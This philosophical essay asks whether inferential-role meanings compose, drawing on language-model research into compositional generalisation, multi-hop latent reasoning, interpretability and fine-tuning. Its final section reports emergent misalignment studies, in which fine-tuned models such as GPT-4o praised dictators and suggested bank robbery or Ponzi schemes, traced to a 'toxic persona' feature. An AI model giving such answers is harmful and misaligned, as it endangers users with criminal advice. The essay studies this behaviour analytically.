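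The mere existence of a function is a very weak requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary language in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. If the language has no synonyms, a list pairing each sentence with its meaning is enough to give a function from the sentence's words and grammar to its meaning. But nobody could use the list to work out the meaning of a sentence that wasn't on it.

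Block's division of labour is reasonable in general, but it fits poorly with his own theory. He introduced narrow meaning to explain what people think and do, and understanding new sentences is one of the things they do. He can reply that a finite mechanism may produce an infinite role, as a short computer program can print an endless list of numbers. That is surely right, but then the mechanism, rather than the role it produces, explains productivity.

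A language model is such a mechanism. Its weights are finite, yet they fix a probability for any sentence after any other, so on Block's definition its behavioural roles compose automatically. It is still unknown whether the network gets the role of "brown cow" by combining what it has learned about "brown" and "cow", or has partly stored the phrase as a unit, and only experiments can settle this.

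### Putting the danger into "brown"

In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh distinguishes two kinds of compositionality that might be required of a role semantics. A theory is *finitistically* compositional if we can state it in a finite number of clauses. It is *atomistically* compositional if each of those clauses also concerns a single word. The usual argument from learning supports only finitistic compositionality, because a finite creature can learn a finite theory even if some of its clauses are about phrases. A role semanticist who accepts only that requirement can account for the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" simply by adding a clause for it.

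The stronger requirement comes from the intuition that we know what a sentence means by knowing what its words mean. McCullagh replies that this intuition concerns meaning in the ordinary sense, and in that sense nobody thinks danger is part of the meaning of "brown cow". The intuition therefore gives Fodor and Lepore no reason to impose the requirement on inferences like Ann's.

He then argues that role semanticists can meet the stronger requirement anyway, with an idea of Brandom's. Only whole sentences can be premises or conclusions, so Brandom gives words roles indirectly, through substitution. Two words have the same role if replacing one with the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. For words with different roles, we can list the sentence frames in which replacing one with the other gives a good inference. McCullagh assigns "brown" and "dangerous" frames like this one:

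Bertha is ___ and is a cow.

For Ann, the inference from "Bertha is brown and is a cow" to "Bertha is dangerous and is a cow" is good. In the frame "Bertha is a cow but is not ___", she can instead replace "dangerous" with "brown". These clauses concern the single word "brown", but they capture what Ann believes about brown cows. The number of clauses is finite because a brain stores finitely many beliefs and a person can derive the rest.

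McCullagh defends letting "brown" lead to "dangerous" only in combination with "cow" by arguing that nearly all inferences have restrictions of this kind. We can go from "John's suit is brown" to "John's suit is coloured", but not from "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown" to "Nothing in Gerald's room is coloured". He also thinks the device is unnecessary in a language with words like "if" and "and", because a speaker can believe that if something is brown and a cow, it is dangerous. This second argument is less convincing because it adds Ann's belief as a premise, and Fodor and Lepore's complaint was that the inference depends on her beliefs and not on her words.

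Stranger still, the construction could equally well assign the inference to danger to "cow", using frames such as "Bertha is ___ and is brown". McCullagh accepts that nothing about composition decides between the two versions. He compares them to different sets of axioms that yield the same theorems, or different manuals for the same kitchen appliance. Having two versions is fine if the theory only has to help an interpreter follow what Ann says. But if it is meant to describe what happens in her head, or in a network, one version may be right and the other wrong.

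McCullagh's construction shows, as he intended, that the inferences in the example can follow from the roles of single words. But he concedes that the results look odd as descriptions of meaning, and suggests that role semanticists may be improving on the ordinary notion instead of analysing it. He adds that without the odd clauses, the theory would still explain the inferences that belong to ordinary meaning. To know which clauses to leave out, though, role semanticists would need the analytic-synthetic distinction they were trying to avoid.

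### Recursive but not compositional

Brandom accepts that his semantics isn't compositional and denies that it needs to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that it is still "fully recursive". The meanings of all the expressions at one level of complexity determine the meanings of those at the next, even though the meanings of a sentence's own parts don't determine its meaning. A speaker who has mastered the simple sentences could then work out the meanings of more complex sentences she has never heard.

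Brandom's formal version defines a sentence's meaning by what it is incompatible with. For example, "Rex is not a dog" is incompatible with any sentence that entails "Rex is a dog", such as "Rex is a poodle". Brandom establishes that entailment by checking that everything incompatible with "Rex is a dog" is also incompatible with "Rex is a poodle". So the meaning of "Rex is not a dog" depends partly on the meaning of "Rex is a poodle", which isn't one of its parts. The definition isn't circular, though, because "Rex is a poodle" is a simpler sentence.

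This would explain productivity if it worked. Brandom grants that the need to explain new sentences is a reason to start from words, but he doesn't think it is decisive. A compositional language might be easier to learn than a merely recursive one, but Fodor and Lepore have to show that ours *must* be compositional.

In *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, Fermüller and Hafner (2022) object that Brandom's claim about recursion assumes something that doesn't fit the uses he intends for the theory. The brown cow example raises a further difficulty. For Ann, "Bertha is brown", "Bertha is a cow" and "Bertha is harmless" are incompatible as a set of three, although any two of them are compatible. The recursion can't generate that fact, because all three sentences are simple. The fact has to be given at the bottom level, along with every similar fact about other combinations of simple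 sentences. Twenty simple sentences form more than a million sets. Nobody has to list them all, since adding sentences to an incompatible set never makes it compatible, but a theory of learning would still have to explain how a speaker masters the bottom level.

In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Lepore (2001) object to starting from sentences. Brandom wants to identify singular terms, such as names, by the inferences we can make when we substitute one word for another. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name the same man, we can replace either with the other, whereas we can replace "red" with "coloured" but not the reverse. Fodor and Lepore reply that "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the reverse, although "Magdalen" and "Oxford" are both names. Their example counts against a simple test for names, but not against giving words roles through substitution, because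 those roles don't require the inferences to go both ways.

Jason Stanley makes the more practical objection that linguists who assign "dog" the set of dogs, and build up the truth conditions of sentences from there, have explained far more constructions than those who assign it a set of inferences. This is evidence that reference is a better starting point for studying phrases, though it doesn't show that a role-based account is impossible.

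### Phrases without roles of their own

Paul Horwich takes a different approach, which he calls deflationary. He thinks compositionality puts no constraint on what makes a word mean what it does. On his view, the meaning of "brown cow" is whatever results from combining, as adjective and noun, a word that means what "brown" does with a word that means what "cow" does. To understand the phrase is just to understand the two words and know how they go together.

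If this is right, Fodor and Lepore's original argument fails even if inferential roles don't compose. A word could get its meaning from its role while a phrase got its meaning from its construction. The phrase's role would include the inference to "dangerous", but that role wouldn't be its meaning. Their argument assumes what Horwich calls uniformity, that if word meanings are roles, phrase meanings are too.

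In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, Fodor and Lepore concede that compositionality alone rules out very little, but argue that it rules out a lot when combined with the facts it is supposed to explain. Systematicity requires "John" to mean the same in "John snores" as in "John swims", so word meanings can't vary with context. They think this excludes stereotypes, because the stereotype of swimming involves fins for flounders but not for people. They also point out that people who understand "dogs bark" almost always understand "dogs" and "bark". They say the best explanation is that the word meanings are literally parts of the sentence's meaning, which would make uniformity true.

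Horwich can easily answer the point about "dogs bark" without assuming uniformity. If understanding a sentence just is understanding its words and how they combine, nobody could understand the sentence without understanding the words. The demand for stable word meanings is more serious, but it is a problem for inferential roles only if a word's role varies from one sentence to another. A role that covers all the sentences containing the word is the same in each of them.

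Horwich's account of understanding is less secure. Someone can know all the words in a sentence and its grammar and still be baffled by it. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" means that dogs that other dogs follow follow dogs, but most people need a moment to see this. Fodor and Lepore compare this to a bank account. A person who knows her opening balance, deposits and withdrawals has all the information that determines her current balance, but she may not have done the sum. Horwich replies that the comparison fails because knowledge of a language is implicit. They answer that an implicit process can still take steps, which seems right. But they acknowledge that how people work out sentences is a separate matter from what gives words their meanings.

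Horwich's view therefore still allows inferential roles to be the meanings of words, though not of phrases. It doesn't settle which inferences give a word its meaning. If the role of "cow" covers every sentence the word occurs in, it covers "Bertha is a brown cow", so Ann's inference from that sentence to "Bertha is dangerous" is still part of what she means by "cow".

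## Evidence on composition in language models

Fodor and Lepore held that a word must contribute the same thing to every phrase it occurs in, so that anyone who knows the words can work out a new phrase. Researchers can now test whether a network trained only on how words are used does anything like this, by examining both its answers and the steps that produce them.

### How "cow" picks up "brown"

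A transformer has one fixed starting vector for each token, so "brown" begins as the same list of numbers in every sentence. In each layer, attention mixes in the context, and a second step, which includes a threshold, processes each token's vector separately. Models that read in both directions therefore give "brown" one vector beside "cow" and another beside "bread". Models such as GPT use only the preceding context, so in "brown cow" only the vector for "cow" reflects the combination. These models also give "brown" different vectors in "the cow is brown" and "the bread is brown", where the noun comes first.

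Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, one for brown things and one for cows. "Brown" starts as (1, 0) and "cow" as (0, 1). At "cow", attention gives a weight of 0.8 to "brown" and 0.2 to "cow" itself, and the layer adds the weighted sum to the vector already there:

(0, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 1.2).

Suppose also that the second step computes

danger = max(0, brown + cow − 1.5).

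This gives a danger of 0.5 for "brown cow". For "green cow", "green" is (0, 0), so the vector is (0, 1.2) and danger is 0. Danger is also 0 for "brown bread". The network links brown cows with danger, as Ann does, but not other cows or other brown things. A real model uses thousands of numbers and transforms the vectors before adding them, but it can single out a combination in the same way.

In one sense this meets Fodor and Lepore's requirement. The starting vector for "brown" never changes, and neither do the weights that mix it with its neighbours. But "bank" has the same starting vector in sentences about rivers and about loans, so that vector alone doesn't settle what the word means. The mixing rule also contains more than grammar. If we change the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5, the network stops linking brown cows with danger, although the starting vectors and the word order are the same.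 Ann's opinion of brown cows is therefore in the rule for combining the words. If such a rule can contain anything a speaker believes, every system is compositional. A holist could follow Block and count the threshold as part of the roles of "brown" and "cow", which restores compositionality but makes the words' meanings unstable again.

More informative tests check whether a representation that the network forms in one context has the same function in another, and whether the network can handle combinations that were not in its training data.

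### Practice at combining new words

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a test for whether a speaker understands sentences by combining word meanings. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences, one speaker might know the 20 word meanings and how to combine them, while another might have learned all 100 sentences whole. They agree about every sentence, but if we teach them a new name in a single sentence, only the first speaker will understand that name with the other nine predicates. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compares Evans's test to the tests that machine-learning researchers now use.

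Earlier neural networks often failed tests of whether they could combine familiar words in new ways. In one called SCAN, a network has to turn instructions into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the network then has to carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) found that an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, though it made no errors on new instructions of the kinds it had been trained on.

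They then trained a transformer differently, on a long series of small tasks in which the words' meanings kept changing. Each task came with some examples and some new instructions. The network had to learn to pick up a word's meaning from the examples and use it in new combinations, because storing one meaning for "jump" in the weights would not have helped. The table gives the error rates, including those on COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas.

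| Test | Ordinary training | Training on changing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles and new words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Lake and Baroni also compared a network with 25 people on an invented language. For example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant showing the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. After 14 examples, people got 80.7% of new instructions right and the network got 82.4%. The network's mistakes also resembled people's, but this is less impressive because its training deliberately included human-like mistakes at about the human rate.

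Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack systematicity. These results count against that as a claim about networks in general, since a change in training removed the failures. However, the network still failed on every SCAN instruction that needed a longer output than those in its training, and on every example of three new kinds of sentence structure in COGS. A symbolic system with the right rules would have handled these automatically. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the tasks in training.

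Lake and Baroni trained their network for the coloured circles task on 100,000 invented languages. Chatbots don't get this training, but Russin and colleagues suggest that predicting ordinary text may give similar practice. For example, a story introduces a character's name once and then uses it in many new sentences. To predict those sentences well, a model has to learn the name from its context.

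### Two facts and a missing conclusion

Many recent tests measure whether models can combine facts instead of words. Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 family models often answered two simple questions correctly but failed the question that combined them, as Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. For example, a model might correctly name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's wife, but fail to name the wife of the performer of "Imagine". Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

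The name "compositionality gap" is a little misleading. Someone can understand "the wife of the performer of 'Imagine'" without knowing who she is, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to compose the phrase's meaning. The gap matters more to inferential role semantics, because a model that has both facts but doesn't draw the conclusion is missing an inference that the facts support.

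Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models as the share of combined answers a model got wrong when it got each step right on its own. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but didn't shrink between the two largest. It was smaller in models that write out reasoning before they answer. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini, and 41% and 31% for a similar pair from DeepSeek. The prompts gave ten examples, such as a book's title followed by its author's year of birth, without naming the relation, so models may have failed some questions because they didn't work out what was being asked.

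Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed that uncertainty by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts. The models could then answer the combined question about those 243 pairs fairly well if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

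The same models could combine facts without writing anything out when both facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They often could, too, when only one of the facts was invented. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python often correctly named the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The failure with Russ and Hay therefore can't be explained by a general inability to combine separately learned facts.

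A model may also answer a question correctly without composing the facts it involves. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appeared together in the training data, a model may correctly name the country that hosted the Olympics in the year she was born without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first item and answer might have occurred together in training.

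Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, also tried to rule out shortcuts by asking questions that combine facts in unusual ways, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question, which gave them more tokens to compute with but no information about the answer. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score was 46%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off directly, so there is a small chance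 that it sometimes used hidden reasoning.

Much smaller models can fail even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that requires following one of those links. No model tested, with up to 8 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens, reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The ability to combine facts without writing out the steps seems to develop gradually and late, and to depend heavily on how the model learned the facts.

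### From Dallas to Austin

A right answer doesn't reveal whether a model took the intermediate step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for that step in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its own units, and traced which features activated which others:

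1. "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and these activate features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features for capitals, and these activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The features for Texas and for naming a capital together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

A shortcut to the answer operates alongside these steps.

Because the substitute is only an approximation, the researchers tested the steps in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

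They then changed the middle step from Texas to California. They identified the features for California using the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California would not have had this effect.

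This comes close to what Fodor and Lepore asked of a constituent. A representation of California taken from one sentence and put into another made the contribution one would expect from California. The two sentences differed by only one word, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the contribution stays the same in very different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

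Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models don't always take the middle step in a two-step task. They checked whether the middle item, such as a film's director, could be read from a Llama 3 model's activations before it answered correctly. When the model turned an English word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first. When it went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director almost never did. The middle item tended to be missing in tasks where adding roughly the same vector to each input led to the answer (r² = 0.65). Its presence was much less closely related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). They suggest that the model treats some combinations as units, as people treat idioms, and works out others step by step. Their method could have missed a middle step stored in some other form, but the contrast between tasks is hard to explain if the model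 handled them all in the same way.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied how reusable representations develop. They trained small transformers on invented facts of the form "A is related to B" and on some combinations of two facts. At various points in training, they took the vector for B that the network computed from one fact and inserted it while the network processed a question that reached B through a different fact. Early on, this usually made the answer wrong, so the network represented B differently depending on which fact led to it. Later the vectors became interchangeable, and at about the same time the network began to answer new combinations correctly. In these networks, constituents came to make the same contribution in different contexts as a result of training.

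Even then, the networks never learned to use a fact as the second step if it had appeared only on its own. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. When a network recalls a single fact, the early layers find the answer and the later ones pass it on. In a two-step question, the later layers have to look up the second fact, which they haven't learned to do. Running the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use what the first had learned, removed the failure. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design of this kind.

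### Trained on use, but composed of what?

Gilbert Ryle thought that meaning is use, and that use depends so much on context that no word contributes the same thing to every sentence it appears in. As Russin and colleagues describe it, he therefore rejected compositionality. Fodor and Lepore saw a similar conflict but rejected inferential roles instead. Language models make the conflict look less serious. They learn from the use of words, without a dictionary or rules of meaning, and some learn to reuse representations in new combinations. So a theory that starts from use doesn't have to treat productive behaviour as a mystery.

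Russin and colleagues also distinguish compositional behaviour from the mechanism that is supposed to explain it. The classical argument is that the mechanism must be present wherever the behaviour is, because nothing else could produce it. In language models, the behaviour seems to come from a mixture of reused parts, stored answers and shortcuts. This weakens the argument for people too, although it doesn't show that their compositional behaviour comes from the same mixture.

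Evidence that a model combines meanings doesn't establish that those meanings are inferential roles. A word's meaning needn't consist in how a system learned it. A child may learn "giraffe" from picture books without meaning a picture by it. A role semanticist can say that the Texas features mean Texas partly because, together with features for naming a capital, they lead to "Austin". An atomist can say that they mean Texas because text about Texas typically activates them, and that they lead to "Austin" because the model has also learned a fact about Texas. Both would expect "Sacramento" when California features replace the Texas features, so that result doesn't favor either view.

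The atomist has a small advantage here. The step to "Austin" looks synthetic, like Ann's step from "brown cow" to "dangerous", because Texas could move its capital to Houston without changing what "Texas" means. But nothing in the traced computation marks the step as synthetic, because the network reaches "Austin" through the same kinds of features and weights that it would use for an inference guaranteed by meaning.

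## Does fine-tuning change what every word means?

If nothing inside a network marks off the inferences that give a word its meaning, then any training that changes an inference might change a meaning too. Companies fine-tune nearly every model they release, so the worry applies to most of the models people use. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A step of fine-tuning changes almost every weight in a model.
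2. Changing the weights changes some of the model's inferences.
3. If holism is true, changing any inference changes the meaning of every word.
4. So if holism is true, every step of fine-tuning changes what every word means.

If the conclusion is true, a model that learns one new fact about Finnish tax law no longer means the same thing by "dog." The argument is valid, but each of its premises can be false.

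### Weights, coordinates and inferences

The first premise is nearly true of ordinary training. Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights, moves every trainable weight up or down by about the same amount in its first step. A formula in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows this.

Engineers often save effort, however, by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for this method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA:

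W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

*W₀* is a frozen table of weights, *B* is a tall, narrow table with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α sets the size of the change. If *W₀* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and *r* is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product *BA* is still a full table, so nearly every entry of *W* changes.

But training can also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes work by Turner and colleagues in which adding a rank-1 matrix to a single weight matrix changed a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. So the number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes.

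A rotation shows why the second premise can fail. Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, "dog" becomes (0, 1) and "wolf" becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Every coordinate has changed, but the cosine is 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8, still 0.8. If we rotate the weights applied to these vectors to match, the model gives the same answers.

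Real fine-tuning is messier than this example, which shows only that new weights don't guarantee new inferences. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning rotates the main directions in a model's weights, and that a method that limits this rotation keeps the activations closer to the original model's. The second premise is true if an inference is an exact probability, since a training step nearly always shifts some probabilities, but it is often false if an inference is a step that the model either takes or doesn't.

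The third premise holds only for a full holist, who counts every difference in a word's role as a difference in its meaning.

### Where a word lies and what lies near it

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend a more relaxed holism, on which the broader pattern of relations matters but the exact numbers don't. They distinguish absolute instability, a change in the positions of the words' vectors, from differential instability, a change in the distances between them. Rotating the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" together produces a lot of absolute instability but no differential instability. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication, because for a holist a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, not in its coordinates.

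They then measured how much differential instability new text causes. They started with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. For each word, they counted the words that occurred within ten places on either side, and they compared the resulting lists by cosine. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has fewer than 1,500 words, and repeated the counts and comparisons.

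| | "know" | "glass" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the novel | 1,405 | 2 |
| Uses in the story | 3 | 5 |
| Nearest words before | understand, it, see, think, feel | chandeliers, prisms, brocade, couches, paintings |
| Nearest words after | understand, it, see, think, feel | saucer, waiter, table, leaves, sun |

Every cosine for "know" changed slightly. Its cosine with "understand", for example, rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528. But the nine words nearest to "know" stayed in the same order, whereas all nine nearest to "glass" were replaced. The story takes place in a café, where a glass is something to drink from. The word counts explain the difference well, since Hemingway supplied only 0.2% of all the uses of "know" but 71% of the uses of "glass".

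Their second test used word2vec and far more text. They trained one model on 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds about 21 million words. "Can" kept the same ten nearest words, and only the last two changed places. "Atomism" kept seven of its ten, including "dialectical" and "marxian". It did not change as "glass" did, even though it occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia.

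Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They regard the remaining instability as a virtue, since a theory of meaning should reflect the change in "glass". Their account makes the conclusion of the training argument much less alarming but doesn't refute it. A full holist can still argue that every meaning changed, because every cosine did.

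The tests have limits, some of which the three of them acknowledge. Both methods give a word one vector for all its uses, so they can't distinguish "glass" in "a glass of brandy" from "glass" in "a pane of glass". Word2vec also gives different results on each run, so with only one model for each body of text, some of the change in "atomism" may be due to chance. The three of them also set no threshold for when two meanings are similar enough. They suggest that success in communication comes in degrees and that people notice a failure only when it has consequences, as when a host serves marrowfat peas to a guest who said she liked peas but meant another kind.

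A further difference matters more for language models. In a count, every use of a word has the same weight, old or new, so a short story can't outweigh a long novel. In fine-tuning, the network adjusts only to the new examples, and nothing in the basic procedure balances them against the text it learned from earlier. A few thousand examples could therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

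### What fine-tuning moves inside a language model

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applies nearly the same distinction to a language model. It measures how far the vectors for entities held out of the training data moved during fine-tuning, and separately how much the distances among those vectors changed. Both measures rose, so the vectors weren't just moving as a block. Fine-tuning had changed the relations even among entities that the training was not about, though the pattern suggested local interference rather than widespread change.

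Distances don't reveal which concepts a model gains or loses. For that, researchers use a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that they train on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the equations. For a text *x*, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths f_j(x) and rebuilds the activations of both models from it:

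ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j^base + b_base
ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j^chat + b_chat

Each feature *j* has one direction, d_j, in the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and another in the chat model fine-tuned from it. If the direction in one model has a length near zero, only the other model uses the feature.

The crosscoder found 73,728 features in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of these, 62,373 had directions of similar length in both versions, 134 belonged only to the chat version and 5 only to the base version. The rest fell in between. Many of the 134 concerned chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or noticing that a user has said something false. Minder and colleagues also compared a chat model with a version trained further on medicine, and a reasoning model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards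 good answers. They found no features that only the later model had in either comparison.

If these numbers are even roughly right, chat training adds a few concepts and leaves most of the others in place. But the real overlap may be smaller. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that the usual training objective favours shared features over exclusive ones. The crosscoder also missed much of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues moved all of its chat features into the base model's activations, the gap between the models' predictions closed by only 59%. And a shared feature needn't have the same role in both models, because later layers may use it differently.

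Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested roles more directly. They gave a model a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from a true one, "The city of Paris is in France". If this shifted the model's output towards "true", the vector carried relevant knowledge. The positions where this worked were almost the same in a base Llama model and its chat version, with correlations of 0.98 or more. That alone shows little about whether the vectors at those positions have the same content, so the researchers also moved vectors between the two models. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but vectors from the chat model often failed in the base model. So chat training seems to preserve the old representations and add new ones that the base model can't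 use.

They also compared two directions in the activations. The direction that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false barely changed, while the direction that governs whether it refuses a request changed a great deal. This fits the everyday view that training can change what someone is willing to do without changing what she believes, let alone what she means.

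The amount of change varies with the training and the layer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the overlap between the features active in a model and in its starting point fell steadily from 100% to about 72%, with the most drift in the last layers. Fine-tuning did more damage to CLIP, a model of pictures and captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that only 43% of the original features survived, even after researchers averaged the new weights with the old. Some of that loss may come from the autoencoder used to measure it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on an earlier checkpoint can fit a later one badly, but fit it well after a little more training. Even then, the individual features weren't always as useful as before.

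### Insecure code and bank robbery

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that fine-tuning has limited effects. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The training data had nothing to do with politics or crime, but the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. Nadaf gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

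The change in what the model does with code apparently spread to everything else because of what the examples implied about whoever was writing the answers. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same code with the request reworded, so that the user wanted insecure examples for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. If it had spread merely because everything in the network is connected, it should have spread about as far in the second version, so the result supports holism less than it first appears to. The contrast is less secure in smaller models. Nadaf found no more misalignment in the answers of a model with 14 billion weights after training on the insecure code than after training on the educational version.

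Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used an autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's responses to ordinary text, to compare the model's features before and after training, and picked out ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

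On this account, the model had learned to write in the voices of many different characters long before fine-tuning, and the bad examples made the nasty characters more prominent. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the process as the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

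It seems very unlikely that fine-tuning changed the meanings of the model's words. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. These suggestions are both relevant and bad only if "bank", "robbery" and "money" mean what they usually do. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also cut the misalignment almost to zero. A full holist can say that every meaning changed and then almost changed back, but it is hard to see what this description explains.

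It is less clear whether the model's beliefs changed. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, which suggests that its conduct changed but its beliefs did not. Other features did produce factual errors, and different training data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can be misaligned in entirely different ways. A model that gives a false answer might believe it or might be writing as a liar, and its answers alone don't show which. It would help if researchers repeated Du and colleagues' comparison of the directions for truth and refusal on misaligned models.

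The best description is probably that the model's dispositions changed, in a way that leaves most of its inferences available. Suppose that the probability of an answer *A* to a prompt *C* is an average over the characters *k* that the model might write as:

P(A | C) = Σ P(k | C) × P(A | C, k).

Suppose a villain starts with a weight of 0.001 and recommends a crime 90% of the time, while no other character ever recommends one. The model then recommends a crime in 0.09% of its answers. If fine-tuning raises the villain's weight to 0.2, the rate rises to 18%, although no character draws any inference that it didn't draw before. On Field's definition of a role, which includes the probability of every sentence given every other, a huge number of roles have changed. But if a prompt described a suitable villain, the old model would answer much as the new one does without that prompt. Most of the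 roles are still there, and fine-tuning has changed which part of them the model uses by default.

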